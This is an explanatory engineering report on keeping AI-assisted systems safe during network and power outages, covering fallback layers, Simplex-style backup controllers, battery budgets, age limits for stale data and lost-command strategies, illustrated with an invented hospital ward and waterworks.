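The two defaults differ because nobody can undo an attack, whereas a team can scan a program after building it and fix any flaws before anyone installs it. Blocking every build would also delay urgent repairs, including security repairs. This reasoning does not hold if the pipeline releases each program as soon as it is built, because users then receive unscanned code. A safer default is to allow the build but block the release until a scan succeeds.

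The choice is harder when an attacker can cause the failure. An attacker can get bad code past a scanner that fails open by crashing it, or disable a weapon that fails closed by jamming it. CSIS describes most of today's unmanned systems as scrap once jamming, terrain or distance cuts their link, so a military that faces jamming has a strong incentive to let its weapons keep operating without one.

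### When people work around a check that fails closed

Failing closed can deny people a service they need, and people who have been locked out once may bypass the control to avoid being locked out again. Suppose the invented hospital has a medicine cabinet that checks every withdrawal with a remote service, which is unreachable 5% of the time. If the cabinet fails open, the check covers 95% of the month. If it fails closed and nobody interferes, no medicine leaves unchecked. But if the nurses respond by wedging the door open for more than 5% of the month, the check covers less time than if the cabinet had failed open. One weekend would be enough, since it is almost 7% of a 30-day month.

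The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive lists deteriorating communications among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's aims, and expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Similarly, a medicine cabinet that never opened would be useless to the ward, even though it would never release the wrong drug.

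Designers can often avoid this all-or-nothing choice by reducing the system's authority in steps. Open Security Architecture's *CP-12 Safe Mode*, another entry from the NIST catalogue, describes a predefined mode in which a system performs only selected functions that it can manage on limited power or with a weak connection. Staff or software can switch this mode on. The medicine cabinet could release emergency drugs offline, require a second nurse's code before releasing opioids, and keep everything else locked. At the waterworks, the AI could adjust the dose for the first hour, but only within 10% of the last dose based on real readings. The plant could then use a fixed dose until the sixth hour and close the intake after that.

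This answers much of the objection, but reduced modes also add work. Each one needs a trigger that works without the network, and staff have to be able to see which mode the system is in. Each also has to be tested, and a night nurse has to remember it, so two or three are probably enough. Some actions, such as opening a door, have no partial version. For these, an official override is better than a wedge in the door. The cabinet could record who used the override and when, and lock itself again after an hour.

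### Rules that stop applying when the link drops

An AI system that seems unaffected by a failure may be running without the rules that limited it. NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an opinion piece by the engineer Steve Yates for a US engineers' society, compares newer AI systems with programmable logic controllers, the small computers that have run industrial machinery for decades. These controllers hold their instructions and safety limits at the machine, so they can close a valve without contacting anything else. The network adds only monitoring and coordination. In many newer systems, the AI model runs on site, but a cloud service enforces its rules and keeps the log. If the link fails, the model keeps making decisions with nothing to enforce those rules.

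Suppose the invented hospital adds drug pumps. A model on the ward adjusts each patient's dose, and a cloud service rejects any dose above the doctor's limit. When the mobile link drops, the model keeps adjusting doses but nothing enforces the limit. The hospital may have chosen a local model so that the pumps would keep working during outages. Storing the limit in the pump solves the problem, because the pump can then block an excessive dose with or without a connection.

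For AI in general, Yates recommends enforcing the rules and recording decisions where the machine acts, then reconciling the records when the link returns. An engineer reviewing a design should ask for a specification of how the system behaves while cut off, including what happens if the supplier updates or withdraws a model that the site can't reach. If none exists, the engineer should record that as a finding.

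The argument holds for any system built this way, but Yates doesn't say how many are. Neither of the article's two accidents is an example of an AI causing harm because an outage had removed its rules. In 2023, a driverless truck at an Australian coal mine hit an excavator after it had reconnected, and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco the same year had a working connection. Yates also accepts that the older arrangement still works where fixed safety limits at the machine restrict what the AI can do.

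The article is more convincing on how easily a link can fail. A contract that promises 99.9% availability still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and many contracts don't count outages shorter than a minute. In February 2024, one misconfigured piece of equipment caused a 12-hour outage across a US mobile carrier's network, which is twice the break-even time at the invented waterworks.

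### When to leave the AI in industrial control

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies applies many of these ideas to industrial sites. The agencies want each operator to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual work, and to set thresholds for when to stop using the AI, such as when its outputs no longer meet the site's standards for performance or safety. They also want the site's existing safety and incident procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

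The agencies don't say what the thresholds should be. A threshold based only on the AI's own output works poorly during a data failure, because an estimate made from missing readings can look steady. The waterworks could use two triggers that don't depend on the AI. It would stop using the AI after an hour without a river reading, when the fixed dose takes over, or immediately if a separate chlorine sensor downstream gave a reading outside the permitted range.

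The agencies also advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in its decisions, citing safety and the delays that AI can introduce. At a site with remote operators, though, an outage can cut off the operator as well as the data. The design then needs a default action for when the operator cannot be reached, as well as for when readings are missing.

They are firmer about language models, writing that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" at industrial sites because AI can invent plausible but false information. Language models have become much more capable since December 2025, so that argument is probably weaker than it was. But a site still can't reach a hosted model when its network link is down, and even with a good link the answer may come too late for a process that needs a response within a fraction of a second. The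 same model may also answer differently when given the same readings twice, which makes it harder to test. An operator could still use a language model to help interpret an alarm, while a simpler device decides whether to close a valve.

The agencies also suggest checking, before buying AI, whether an established method would work. For the waterworks, a conventional controller with an on-site chlorine sensor might be accurate enough, and it would not depend on a network link.

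Unlike the EU AI Act, the guidance is voluntary, so a buyer who wants these protections has to put them in the contract. The agencies recommend asking whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and specifying when the operator can switch off its AI features. The hospital could do the same with its supplier, and also ask what the nurses' screen will show in the first minute after the link drops.

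## Building a fallback that runs without the network

When the mobile link drops, the hypothetical hospital loses access to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so the fallback must already be on the ward. Designers usually plan several layers, each simpler than the one above. The layers on this ward might be as follows, with assumed wattages.

| Layer | Power | Data | Staff | What it misses |
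|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote model | Gateway (5 W), mobile mast, remote servers | Vital signs, laboratory results, patient history | Nurses to answer alerts | Trouble that none of these data show |
| Smaller local model | Gateway and a small computer (up to 10 W) | Vital signs from the past few hours | The same nurses, and a technician to update it | Trouble that shows only in laboratory results or the history |
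| Fixed rules | Gateway, with almost nothing extra | The latest readings | The same nurses, probably with more false alarms | Slow changes that stay within the limits |
| Manual rounds | A torch and hand-held instruments | Whatever the nurse measures | Both nurses, for about an hour per round | Anything that starts and becomes serious between rounds |

Suppose the heart rate of the patient who bleeds internally at two in the morning climbs from 75 to 115 beats per minute over three hours. A local model that follows trends could raise an alarm, but a rule that responds only above 130 would not. The hospital could add a rule for any rise of 30 beats per minute within three hours, but that rule would also trigger alarms for patients who had a fever or had just walked to the toilet.

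A fallback layer helps only if it can run without something the layer above it needs. Here the local model and the rules can both run without the mobile link, but they get their readings through the gateway. If the gateway breaks, the ward goes straight to manual rounds. Sensors that sound their own alarm at the bedside would fill that gap.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

For systems that act, engineers have a standard way to combine a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that they can. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this *Simplex architecture* in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides of the same title, which summarise the article, list the parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the process and may include software that is hard to verify, such as a neural network,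 while a high-assurance controller stands by. Decision logic switches control to the high-assurance controller while that controller can still bring the process back to safety.

Under *Simplex*, the simple controller only has to be able to keep the process safe or return it to safety, not do everything the complex one does (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its backup used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

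A simple backup can improve reliability more than several complex ones. In Sha's model, which Foo reproduces, a program's chance of running for a fixed period without failing is exp(−*C*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort that went into it. With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, one program succeeds 90% of the time. If three teams split the same effort and each build a version, each version succeeds 74% of the time and a majority vote among them succeeds 83% of the time. If half the effort instead goes into one complex program and half into a backup a tenth as complex, at least one of the two works 99.6% of the time. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch always selects the one that works. Even when the backup works, it performs only the critical functions.

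### When the switch has to act

The switch to the fallback has to happen before the process reaches its safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. A car that can slow down at a rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed is no more than √(2*ad*).

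The switch also has to allow for the time until its next check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which the switch calculates whether the process could cross a safety limit at any point if the complex controller kept control for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. If it could, the simple controller has to take over immediately.

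Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank 300 cm deep. The water can rise by at most *r* = 4 cm a minute, the switch checks the level every *T* = 2 minutes, and the valve takes *c* = 5 minutes to close, with the flow falling steadily to zero. The AI may keep control only while

level + *rT* + *rc*/2 < 300

The second and third terms are 8 cm and 10 cm, so the simple controller has to start closing the valve when the water reaches 282 cm. At 295 cm the tank could overflow even if the valve started to close immediately.

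A wider margin is safer but interrupts normal work more often. The US Air Force faced this trade-off with Auto GCAS, a system that takes over a fighter jet when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. To set the margin, researchers had asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers then set the system to act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot warned a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

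The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is good evidence that a simple automatic recovery can work in service, but the system overrides a human pilot, not an AI.

Most evidence on learned controllers comes from research systems. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reported that Simplex kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. A switch can be too cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version for driverless cars whose only response was a full stop. In their version, the safety software first sends the AI the limits its planned action would break and requests another action. It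 overrides the AI only if the second action is also unsafe.

### Why the switch needs its own sensors and power

In the original Simplex design, the simple controller protects against faults in the complex one, but not against faults in components they share. Abdi and colleagues note that an operating-system crash can also stop the simple controller or the switch. *S3A* (2012) describes a later version that moves the simple controller and the switch to a separate chip. A shared sensor remains a problem, and Abdi and colleagues' design assumes that faults do not alter sensor readings.

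Suppose the tank's level sensor freezes at 200 cm. The AI and a switch that uses the same sensor both calculate that 100 cm of room is left. If the water keeps rising at 4 cm a minute, the tank overflows after 25 minutes and neither acts. A separate float at 282 cm could still trigger the backup. If the AI and the switch share a power supply, a power cut stops both and leaves the motor-driven valve open. The backup therefore needs its own battery, or a spring that closes the valve when the power fails.

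A second copy of the same software is a poor fallback. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. Bansal and colleagues make a similar case for using different algorithms or types of sensor.

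A backup that acts on bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If the navigation unit is faulty, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, so the pilot loses the system's protection but stays in control of the aircraft.

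The ward's system only warns, so it has no controller to replace. It can run the fixed rules all the time and let either the AI or the rules raise an alarm, which removes a switchover that could fail. However, nurses then get the false alarms from both.

### A telescope with four levels

*JW-ASTClaw*, the solar-telescope system with a chain of fallbacks, shows how a switch between AI models can work. A health monitor keeps calling the remote language model and allows 5 seconds for each answer. After three failed calls in a row, the system moves down a level, in less than a minute. A single successful call moves it back up, so it could switch back and forth on an unstable link.

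The check tests only whether the model responds, so a model that promptly returns a bad instruction would pass. Separate software therefore compares every command with the telescope's physical limits before the command runs.

At the second level, the programs that analyse images stop using a language model and produce plain data summaries in under a tenth of a second. A local model with 27 billion parameters is supposed to take over the decisions. If that fails too, the telescope returns to the rule-based scheduler that ran it for two and a half years, and a human observer is the last resort. The old scheduler recognises only clear or cloudy skies, so staff who relied on the AI to detect solar flares or images spoiled by wind would have to look for these themselves.

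The team installed the system at its station in April 2026, but did most of the validation by replaying archived observations. The team used the remote model only for validation and plans to cut the station off from outside networks in normal operation. The local model would then be the main model, so its missing benchmark matters more than it would for an ordinary backup. The remote model's accuracy would be little evidence of the local model's accuracy.

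### Offline X-rays and a power-status card

Clinics with weak connections can run the AI on site and send the data later. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence in pediatric imaging* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) recommends this and gives the example of a portable X-ray machine with offline AI that screens for tuberculosis. A patient could get a result on the spot, and a radiologist elsewhere could review the image once the connection returned.

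*Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency* (Frehywot and Vovides, 2026) mentions offline tuberculosis screening in South African mines as a real case but gives no results. It is a position paper, and the study it cites for this example compared the accuracy of three AI systems in screening migrants. Accuracy on chest X-rays is necessary, but it doesn't show how often the offline equipment works or whether the later uploads arrive. A hospital that wants to copy the arrangement should ask a site that runs this kind of screening for its logs.

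Frehywot and Vovides also describe a laminated power-status card that a nurse manager keeps beside an AI triage tablet. Green means grid or solar power is stable, and staff use the full model. Amber means power is intermittent, and staff use a lighter model on the device. Red means a blackout, and staff use paper. The article presents the card as an illustration and does not report a test of it.

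A card based only on power is cheap and easy to follow at night, but it would often be wrong on the invented ward. The link often fails while the power is on, so the card could show green when nobody could reach the full model. Nurses following it would also switch to paper while the batteries still had hours left. A better card for this ward would use the state of the link and the remaining battery time.

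| Colour | What the gateway shows | What staff use |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Link working, more than 65 minutes of battery left | Full remote model |
| Amber | Link down, more than 65 minutes of battery left | Local model |
| Red | 65 minutes of battery or less, or no display | Paper rounds |

The 65 minutes come from the same reasoning as the water tank. If each patient takes three minutes, two nurses need an hour to check all 40. The gateway updates its display every five minutes, which can add up to five minutes before they see the warning. Nurses who start the first round when the display turns red can finish it before the automatic monitoring stops.

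### Accuracy figures and a label for each layer

A fallback needs its own accuracy figures because a monthly average can hide how poorly it performs. Suppose the full model catches 90% of patients who deteriorate and is available 87% of the time, while fixed rules cover the rest and catch 50%. The average is 0.87 × 90 + 0.13 × 50, or about 85%. That is only about five percentage points below the full model, but the rules miss half of these patients during an outage.

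The supplier's figures for its full model don't show how well the fallback will perform. Nievelstein and colleagues write that compressed models can run on site while preserving accuracy, but whether accuracy is preserved depends on the model and the patients. They also cite a chest X-ray model, trained on adults, whose error rate approached 50% when it was used to detect enlarged hearts in infants. They recommend testing an AI on the local patients before use. For a fallback, that means testing it with only the inputs it will have during an outage and setting its alarm threshold separately, because a risk score of 0.7 may indicate different levels of risk in the full and fallback models.

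The hospital can measure the local model's detection rate by running it silently beside the full one whenever mains power is available. If 30 patients a month deteriorate, this gives close to 360 cases a year, and a measured detection rate of 75% would have a margin of error of between 4 and 5 percentage points. Relying on real outages would take too long, because only about 47 patients a year would deteriorate during them, and the margin would be about 12 points. Someone still has to check the patients' records to find the cases that both models missed.

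Staff also need to see which layer is running, or they may trust a weak fallback too much. The keyword matcher that Bayizere removed posed this danger. A label such as "Local model, no laboratory results" is more useful than "degraded mode". It should appear on each alert as well as on the ward's screen, because a nurse in the corridor may see only a pager. The gateway has to generate the label, since a remote server can't update it once the link is down.

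### A battery budget for the ward

Frehywot and Vovides suggest that buyers state their power needs in the specification, for example that a product "must sustain 4-hour offline inference on a 10 W NPU" (a chip for running neural networks). To check the invented ward against this example, we can assume that its gateway draws 5 W, so a battery that runs the gateway for four hours holds 20 watt-hours (Wh). The computer that runs the local model shares this battery and draws 10 W while working.

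The computer can run continuously, or wake every 5 minutes when new readings arrive. Assume that it needs 20 seconds to wake up and score all 40 patients, and draws 0.5 W while asleep. Its average draw is then

(20 × 10 + 280 × 0.5) / 300 ≈ 1.1 W

Some computers can't sleep and may draw 4 W while idle, which raises the average to 4.4 W.

| What runs on the battery | Total draw | Battery lasts | Paper rounds must start after |
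|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on the gateway | 5 W | 4 h | 2 h 55 min |
| Local model, every 5 minutes, asleep between runs | 6.1 W | 3 h 16 min | 2 h 11 min |
| Local model, every 5 minutes, idle between runs | 9.4 W | 2 h 8 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Local model, continuous | 15 W | 1 h 20 min | 15 min |

If the model ran continuously, the nurses would have to start paper rounds 15 minutes into a power cut. Running continuously would add almost nothing, because new readings arrive only every 5 minutes. It makes sense only if the sensors send a continuous signal, such as a heart trace. The figures also show why a buyer should ask about idle power, which can matter more than the power the model uses while working.

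None of these arrangements can run the local model for four hours. To meet the specification, the hospital would need a larger battery, of about 25 Wh if the computer sleeps and 60 Wh if it runs continuously. It should buy more than that, because batteries lose capacity with age.

Over the 36-hour power cut, the gateway and a sleeping computer need about 221 Wh, and a model that runs continuously needs 540 Wh. A 12-volt car battery rated at 60 amp-hours holds 720 Wh, but regularly draining it below half would shorten its life. The usable 360 Wh would cover the gateway and sleeping computer but not the continuously running model.

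The patients' sensors would still run flat after four hours, leaving the model with no data to analyse. If each sensor draws 0.1 W, keeping all 40 charged adds 4 W and brings the 36-hour total to about 365 Wh. That leaves little or no margin for battery ageing or charging losses, so the ward would need a second car battery or a solar panel.

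## Setting limits on acting on old or missing data

A bigger battery lets the ward's local model run through a long power cut, but the model will also keep producing risk scores when no new readings reach it. A typical model returns a score for any complete set of inputs, and the software that feeds it often fills in missing values. The hospital therefore has to decide how old each input can be before the system stops relying on it, and what the system should do after that.

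### How old readings pass for new ones

Suppose the sensor on the bleeding patient loses its connection at 2:30, half an hour after the bleeding starts. The heart rate has risen from 75 to about 82 and will reach 115 by 5:00. If the pipeline carries the last value forward, the model receives 82 another 30 times. A model that uses trends may lower its risk score, because the heart rate seems to have stopped climbing.

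Other software treats a missing reading as normal. Suppose it adds two points for an abnormal heart rate and two for an abnormal breathing rate, and alerts the nurses when the score reaches four. If a patient has both problems but a loose breathing sensor sends no reading, the software gives a score of two, as if the patient were breathing normally, and doesn't alert the nurses.

A timestamp can also make an old reading look new. If the gateway stores the readings and sends them all at 5:00, and the pipeline stamps each one with its time of arrival, the reading from 2:35 looks as recent as the one from 5:00. The heart rate also appears to jump by more than 30 beats per minute within seconds, and the software may discard this change as a sensor fault. Recording the time of measurement avoids both problems if the gateway's clock is right. Since that clock can reset after a power cut, the pipeline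 should keep both the measurement and arrival times and flag any reading where they are implausibly far apart.

Even correctly timestamped readings can mislead when the software combines readings from different moments. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* gives the example of a data centre where a power spike at 14:03 is combined with a carbon reading from 13:58 and a water reading from 14:00. Someone tracing a fault could then blame the wrong computing job. On the ward, if the software combines a current breathing rate with a half-hour-old heart rate, the patient may never have had both at the same time.

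A developer can give the model the age of each reading as an extra input. This helps only if the training data contained similar gaps, and it may include few or no hospital records with long outages.

### Which old data cause errors

*ChurnBench* (2026) measured how stale data affects AI agents that answer questions from stored business records. In one comparison, the stored copies were 28 days old and the software never checked whether they had expired. Out-of-date records caused 45 errors, 20 involving prices, 15 involving user status and 10 involving user assignments.

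Another version set records of user status and assignments to expire after one day, prices after seven days and contract terms after 30 days. Across three test periods, prices caused 14 of the 15 remaining errors, mostly in spending totals. User status and assignments caused none, because they rarely changed within a day. Contract terms could be a month out of date, but there were only 27 renewals among 56,370 events, so old copies were almost always correct.

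These counts come from office data, so they can't show how many deteriorating patients a ward's model would miss. They suggest that one age limit for all inputs would be too strict for some and too loose for others. To measure the effect on its own model, the hospital could take complete records of patients who deteriorated, delete or freeze readings in patterns copied from its outage logs, and count how many alarms come late or never.

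### Working out an age limit

The age limit for data should depend on how fast the measured quantity can change. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* makes this point about the carbon emissions of grid electricity, which can cross an operator's emissions limit within minutes. A scheduler using a 15-minute-old figure may send work to a site that is already over the limit. The data supplier's publishing interval is a poor guide, because the supplier may have chosen it for its own convenience.

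The time limit on a reading is simple to calculate when the quantity has a known maximum rate of change. The water in the tank from the previous section rises by at most 4 cm a minute, and the backup has to start closing the valve at 282 cm. The system can therefore act on a reading of 200 cm for (282 − 200) / 4, or about 20 minutes, but on a reading of 270 cm for only 3 minutes.

A heart rate has no such clear maximum speed in everyday conditions. A common simple model is a *random walk*, in which the value moves up or down by a random amount at each step. Uncertainty about the current value is then measured by its *variance*, the average squared error of the estimate. Since the steps are independent, their variances add. If the variance is 1 just after a reading and each step adds 1, then after *n* missed readings it is

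1 + *n*

After eight missed readings, or 40 minutes on the ward, the variance is 9. The standard deviation, its square root and roughly the size of a typical error, has tripled from 1 to 3.

To turn this into a limit, the hospital has to choose a unit and a margin. Suppose one unit is 4 beats per minute and the fixed rule raises an alarm above 130. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within two standard deviations of the estimate. The last reading is then usable while

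2 × 4 × √(1 + *n*) ≤ 130 − last reading

| Last heart rate | Missed readings allowed | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 24 | 2 hours |
| 110 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 120 | 0 | None may be missed |

So the limit depends on the patient as well as the sensor. A single limit of 25 minutes would be needlessly short for the patient at 90 and too long for the one at 120.

The random walk can make the limits in the table too strict or too loose. A resting patient's heart rate tends to return to its usual level, so the uncertainty eventually stops growing and the limits are too strict. But if a sudden bleed can raise the heart rate by 2 beats per minute every minute, the patient at 90 could reach 130 in 20 minutes, long before the two-hour limit. A hospital that wants to catch such bleeds has to use the shorter limit and accept that more beds will show "not monitored" during brief faults.

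Some events make a reading obsolete, however recent it is. A blood count from before an operation may be only three hours old, but it can't show how much blood the patient lost during surgery. The pipeline should therefore expire certain inputs when a patient has an operation, receives a transfusion or changes beds.

### When too few readings arrive

An age limit deals with a single gap in the data. When a poor link causes repeated gaps, the designer also needs to know what share of the readings must arrive for the estimates to be of any use. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) answers this for the *Kalman filter*, a standard estimation method that predicts the next value from a model of the process, then corrects the prediction with each new reading. When a reading is missing, the filter keeps the uncorrected prediction, and the prediction's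 uncertainty grows.

The answer depends on whether errors grow or shrink without correction. Let *a* be the factor that multiplies a deviation at each step. If *a* is below 1, deviations fade, as they do in a room that drifts back to the outdoor temperature. If *a* is above 1, they grow, as in a chemical reaction that speeds up as it heats itself. Engineers call such a process unstable. For an unstable process with a single variable, Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the average squared error stays bounded only if the share of readings that arrive is greater than

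1 − 1/*a*²

Each missed reading multiplies the squared error by about *a*². If readings arrive with probability *p*, a run of *n* misses has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so long runs are rare but produce very large errors. Their contribution to the average squared error is roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *a*²ⁿ. This shrinks as the runs get longer only if (1 − *p*)*a*² is less than 1, which is the condition in the formula above.

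The table combines this result with the earlier calculation, again with a starting variance of 1 and an added variance of 1 per step.

| Growth factor *a* | Missed readings before the variance reaches 9 | Share of readings that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never; it levels off at about 5.3 | None |
| 1 (random walk) | 8 | Any share above zero |
| 1.1 | 5 | More than 17% |
| 1.5 | 3 | More than 56% |

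Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold arrival rate is 36%, and found that a slightly higher arrival rate cut the error by a factor of about a thousand. Their text and figure give different arrival rates for this run, so it shows that the error can change suddenly but is weaker evidence of the rate at which the change occurs.

An arrival rate above the threshold can still be too low in practice. With *a* = 1.5 and 60% of readings arriving, the average variance is bounded, but by their formula it is at least 10, more than the 9 reached after eight missed readings in the random walk. Below the threshold, the estimate may be good most of the time but terrible during rare long gaps. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the threshold changes if the designer averages the size of the error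 instead of its square. By the same reasoning as before, the condition becomes *p* > 1 − 1/*a*, which lowers the threshold for *a* = 1.5 from 56% to 33%. A designer who cares most about rare, huge errors should keep the stricter threshold.

The proof also assumes a linear process with a known model, bell-shaped random noise and independent losses. Independence is the hardest assumption to accept here because outages remove many readings in a row. The invented hospital's mobile link works 92% of the time, which is far above any threshold in the table. But if the missing 8% includes a three-hour outage, an estimate with *a* = 1.1 goes 36 readings without correction, and its typical error grows from 1 to about 74. For processes with several variables, the threshold is at least 1 − 1/*a*², where *a* is the fastest growth factor, and may be higher. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman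 Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) gives the exact threshold for a much wider class of linear systems and reports that its analysis extends to losses that come in clusters.

The formula is most useful for ruling out designs. If a process is unstable and its link delivers too few readings on average, better software will not fix the estimate. The designer has to improve the link, move the estimation next to the sensor, or choose a process that is stable without the link.

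### Holding the last command or sending none

Commands from a remote controller to a valve, motor or pump can also go missing. The actuator can then repeat the last command it received ("hold") or apply no input ("zero"). Schenato (2009) compared the two mathematically in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* and found that neither is always better, even though the right command now is probably close to what it was a moment ago.

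Suppose a process has a growth factor of 1.2 and is 1 unit away from its target. A controller can bring the deviation to zero in one step by sending −1.2. If the next two commands are lost, an actuator that applies zero leaves the process on target, while one that holds the last command pushes the deviation to −1.2 and then to −2.64. A designer who plans to hold can reduce this overshoot by having the controller send weaker commands, but the process then takes longer to reach its target.

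Holding does better when large commands are undesirable, for example because they use a lot of fuel or wear out a motor. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the last one is usually still about right. The table gives the total penalty for this process with the best fixed controller for each method, calculated from Schenato's equations. The penalty adds up the squared deviations and, in the last two columns, ten times the squared commands.

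| Commands lost | Zero, free commands | Hold, free commands | Zero, costly commands | Hold, costly commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 21 | 18 |
| 65% | 16 | 96 | 86 | 148 |

When commands carry no penalty, applying zero input after a loss works better than holding the last command at every loss rate. When commands are penalised, holding works better until losses become so common that long runs of repeated commands cause overshoot again. Neither method can stabilise this process once the loss rate reaches 1/*a*², or 69%, the same limit that Sinopoli and colleagues found for lost readings.

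*Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) disagrees, stating that holding the last command is better in most cases, especially while a process is moving to a new state. Schenato's results don't support that as a general rule, since they show that setting the input to zero performs better even during the initial correction when control effort isn't penalized. The 2020 paper also mentions a compromise from earlier work, in which the actuator holds a command for a while and discards it once it is too old. This age limit suits an outage of unknown length better than holding indefinitely.

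Commands can be lost when a busy computer fails to finish its calculation on time, as well as through network faults. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes the same choice for late calculations. The software can stop the late calculation or let it run into the next period. If the calculation continues, the actuator may eventually receive a command based on readings a full period older than usual.

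Schenato's comparison is theoretical and assumes independent losses, so hospitals and factories should not directly copy the strategies that performed best in it. In the equations, "zero" means leaving the process alone near its target. On the invented ward's drug pumps, however, a literal zero would stop the drug, which could be dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure depends on it. A safer equivalent would be the standard dose that the doctor set for that patient.

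A controller can also send a short list of predicted future commands with each message, and the actuator can work through the list if the next message doesn't arrive. Schenato notes that this needs more computing power and bandwidth. The actuator also needs a default for when the list runs out, such as the simple local controller in the fallback design.

### A freshness rule for data centres

A few detailed policies set such limits. Cruzes (2026), who also wrote *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes one in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*. It covers software that decides which data centre should run each computing job, within limits on power, water and carbon. Every input gets a timestamp at its source and a maximum age. Once an input passes that age, the software's response depends on what the input measures.

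| Response | Inputs | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Slow-changing ones, such as water use and outdoor temperature | Uses the latest forecast with a wider range of uncertainty |
| Conservative bound | Safety-critical ones, such as spare power and link capacity | Uses a cautious value, such as the lowest of the past hour |
| Hold | Ones with no safe substitute, such as the alarm state of a link that may be switching to its backup path | Makes no new decisions until fresh data arrive |

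The last row prevents the easy mistake of assuming that a silent link is healthy. Software that made this assumption could send traffic over a failing link and cause an outage while trying to improve performance.

The middle row's limit, the lowest value of the past hour, can still be too high. Suppose spare power has been falling by 1 megawatt every ten minutes and the last reading was 4 megawatts. The lowest value of the past hour is also 4 megawatts, but 20 minutes later only 2 are left. A safer bound would subtract the fastest plausible fall for every minute since the last reading. "Hold" also leaves existing jobs where they are while conditions change, so it needs a time limit and a person to call when the limit expires.

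Cruzes tested the job-placement method in simulated scenarios but did not test the freshness rule, so the rule can be judged only by the reasoning behind it. Most of that reasoning also applies to the ward. A patient's weight changes slowly, so the model can keep using last week's figure. But if nobody has confirmed which patient is in a bed, the system should give no score, because there is no safe substitute for that information.

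Conservative bounds are harder to use in a warning system. If the model replaced every missing heart rate with the highest plausible one, a long link failure would eventually set off an alarm for all 40 beds. Marking the beds "not monitored" avoids these alarms. The highest plausible values can still help nurses decide whom to check first, because they show which patients were closest to trouble when the readings stopped.

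### A heart-surgery trial that flags incomplete data

*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a clinical trial in Kochi, India, which has a written policy for a system that advises nurses. After coronary bypass surgery, patients go home with a wearable heart monitor and answer a chatbot's questions every day for about 24 days. A statistical model estimates their risk of complications, and nurses decide what to do.

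The system does not fill in missing values for the most important predictors, such as an earlier stroke or how well the heart pumps. If one is missing, it issues an "incomplete data advisory", lowers the stated confidence of its prediction and refers the case to a clinician for review. Only complete daily check-ins count, and if a heart recording is poor, the system prompts the patient to repeat it or charge the device. After 48 hours of missed check-ins the patient gets automatic reminders, and after 72 hours a nurse phones the patient.

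Refusing to invent a key value is sensible, but the protocol doesn't specify how much confidence falls. One passage describes a prediction with lower confidence, while another excludes incomplete records and allows risk estimates to be used only when the data meet the quality criteria. A nurse needs to know which applies, because "low risk, low confidence" and "no estimate" call for different responses. The first is easy to misread as reassurance, so a range such as "risk between 5% and 40%" would be clearer.

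The 72-hour wait is more worrying. A patient may stop answering because their phone is dead or they are bored, but also because they are confused, exhausted or back in hospital. In those cases, the missing answers could be an early sign of the complication that the system is meant to catch. The heart monitor may still detect a dangerous rhythm during those three days, but not an infected wound. Calling high-risk patients after one missed check-in would shorten the gap, but it would also mean calling many people who simply forgot.

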